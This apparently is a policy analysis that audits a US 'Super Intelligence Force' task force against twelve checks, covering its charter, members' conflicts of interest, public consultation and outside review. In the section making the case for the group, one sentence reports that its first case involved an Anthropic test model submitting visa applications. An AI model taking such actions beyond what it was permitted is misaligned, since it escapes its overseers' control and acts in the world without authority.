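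Part of the group's work is to carry out an existing agreement. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on implementing it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The task force's advice could inform that decision, although the White House does not seem to have linked the two.

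### How it scored on 5 December

The marks below are as of 51 days after the group adopted its charter. "Not met" means that a document that should exist by now is apparently not public, or that the known facts count against the group. "Not yet knowable" means that the answer depends on something due later. Some marks could change if the White House has released a document that the press did not notice.

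| Check | Mark | Document relied on | Publication by 12 February that would change the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leader, deadline, recipient | Met | Trump's announcement, in Fortune; White House summary of the first meeting, in Reuters | None needed |
| 2. Written mandate | Not met | The same summary, which confirms the group's 120-day term but is no substitute for the charter | The charter, if it names the decision |
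| 3. Omitted risks | Not met | Clayton's remarks to CNBC, in Reuters, which deal only with jobs and the economy | A log of the other omissions |
| 4. Choice of members | Not met | White House list of the council's members | A wider list of authors for the risk report, with the reasons for choosing them |
| 5. Interests | Not yet knowable | None, because the authors' names are not public | Declarations and a list of recusals |
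| 6. Shared facts | Not yet knowable | None, because the summary gives decisions without the discussion | Minutes |
| 7. Confidence and ranges | Not yet knowable | None | The risk report |
| 8. Officials' changes and response | Not yet knowable | None | The council's text as delivered, a table of changes and a dated response |
| 9. Open consultation | Not met | Trump's announcement, which promises outreach without questions or dates | Questions with a 30-day window, and the replies |
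| 10. Search for evidence | Not yet knowable | None | The search method and sources |
| 11. Outside review | Not yet knowable | None | The draft and the reviewers' names |
| 12. Dissent | Not yet knowable | None | The number who disagreed, with their reasons |

The group could correct its failure on the mandate in an afternoon by putting its charter online. Such charters are usually short and routine. For example, DoW's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, the charter of a committee that advises the US defence department, limits membership to 40, expects four meetings a year, provides for ethics training and gives an end date.

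The group deserves some credit on omitted risks, because Clayton said that workforce and economic effects would go to the Department of Labor. This division has a precedent. In April 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao told a public meeting of the science council that, under President Biden's order on AI, the council was to study AI in research while others covered effects on national security, education and labour markets, according to minutes from PCAST (2025). But manipulation and harm to children do not clearly fit any of the three areas in the new risk report, and the group does not seem to have said who will cover them.

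### Who will write the risk report

Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). That was almost seven months before the 120 days began, so the deadline cannot explain whom he chose, though it may have made an existing council more attractive.

The 13 people included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026) reported that two were women and only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a current academic. Of the 30 members under Biden, 14 were women and two thirds belonged to the National Academies. *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, from the education research association AERA,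 notes that the order that set up the present council calls for members with "diverse perspectives". AERA thought the appointments signalled an emphasis on AI and quantum technologies, whereas earlier councils had covered science more broadly.

That emphasis is less of a drawback for a report on AI than it would be for one on fisheries. The council also has room for up to 11 more members and could bring in specialists for the biosecurity chapter. The chapter on model control and accountability is a harder problem. Google and Meta both signed the accord, according to Open Magazine, so Brin and Zuckerberg would be assessing their own companies if they helped write that chapter. Check 5 remains unresolved because they might not work on it.

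Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Having a view does not disqualify him, since most people who know enough about AI to lead such a study will have one. A sceptical chair should have at least one co-author who disagrees, and the report should record where they differed.

It is also unclear which test results the council will use. A small Commerce Department centre, known as CAISSI, assesses the safety of new AI models. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The council may still be able to read the centre's results, but unless they are published, outsiders cannot check conclusions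 that depend on them.

### Who has been able to speak so far

AI companies already have a way to reach the group. Clayton said its plans include "dialogue with the frontier labs", and the working group on the accord gives them regular dealings with officials. Infrastructure providers can go to Kupor's committee. Consumers may be heard by Ferguson's, since his agency exists partly to protect them. Religious organisations and public interest groups have a promise from the president but no committee that obviously deals with them.

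The group still has time to fix this. If it published questions on 7 December, a 30-day window for replies would close on 6 January, leaving 37 days to read them and finish the report. The window would run through Christmas and New Year, so the group would have to call organisations likely to miss it.

The council could also discuss the risk report at a public meeting. It did this with its 2024 report on AI and published the minutes. Because the council includes private citizens, it should normally be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires 15 days' notice of any meeting. To hold the meeting by 12 February, the council would have to announce it by 28 January.

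### The case for the group

Within 11 days of the announcement, the task force had a charter, three committees and a commissioned study. The UN took far longer just to choose the members of its panel.

Some of the problems are urgent enough to justify this speed. Stan reports that the group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the group's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of such incidents would not be tolerated. An incident-reporting system is useful as soon as it works, and Michael's committee can start building one before the risk report is finished.

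Having officials in charge also makes it more likely that someone will act on the advice. Ferguson and Michael will presumably still hold their government posts after February, when an outside panel would have dissolved. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing involving AI. The officials also know which proposals their agencies could carry out.

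Finally, three areas are a realistic amount of work for 120 days. A council that tried to cover every risk in that time would probably produce a page or two on each.

### The case against it

Officials who answer to the president are badly placed to tell him that his policy is inadequate. Clayton is responsible for carrying out the accord, and he also chairs the group that must determine what the government should do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the voluntary promises prove too weak, Clayton would have to report that his own project was not enough.

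The council did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. The White House may have ruled them out, or the council may only have spent its first meeting on organisation. The charter would help settle this, because it should show whether the council can recommend legislation. Without it, the council's scientists may not know which options are worth studying, as happened to the British modellers with lockdown.

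The 120-day deadline does not explain any of the four "not met" marks. The group could have published its charter and a list of omitted risks in October, and it had time for a 30-day consultation. Trump had already chosen the council in March. The deadline may do more harm during the outside review, which will probably fall over the holidays.

If the White House releases only a short summary in February, most of the "not yet knowable" marks will become "not met". The most useful document to publish would be the council's full report, as the task force received it. Readers could then judge its sources and treatment of uncertainty, and compare its findings with what the officials recommended.

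### What such an audit can miss

A group could pass all twelve checks and still give bad advice, or fail most of them and be right. The IPCC published an error about Himalayan glaciers despite its review process, and this task force might design an excellent reporting system without consulting anybody outside government. Nobody seems to have tested whether groups that do well on a list like this give better advice. A researcher could score 30 past task forces on the checklist, then ask specialists who had not seen the scores to grade each report against the evidence available at the time.

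Conveners can also satisfy the checks only on paper, for example by opening a consultation just before a holiday or writing "too little evidence" in the log without having looked for any. Following a procedure reassured the Dutch board members without improving their choices. An auditor should therefore look for changes that resulted from the checks, such as an excluded risk that the group brought back because of a reply, or a finding it reworded after review. A good draft may need few changes, so if there are none, the auditor has to read the replies and reviews to see whether the group ignored something important.

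Most of the checks depend on published documents, so they also count against groups with a good reason for secrecy. A task force under the director of national intelligence will probably learn about software flaws that attackers could exploit, and publishing them would be irresponsible. It could still publish its charter, the names of the report's authors and a set of consultation questions without revealing the flaws.

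Two careful auditors may disagree about a mark. One might pass the Super Intelligence Force on its mandate because the press has reported the general questions, while another might fail it on interests because company heads sit on the council. They should mark separately and publish the rows on which they differ. They should not add the marks into a score, because that would give a missing recusal rule the same weight as a missing name on an announcement.

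An auditor would still need to read the advice itself. In February, they could pick out the five or six factual claims that support the main recommendations and ask specialists with no stake in the outcome to check each one against the research available that month.
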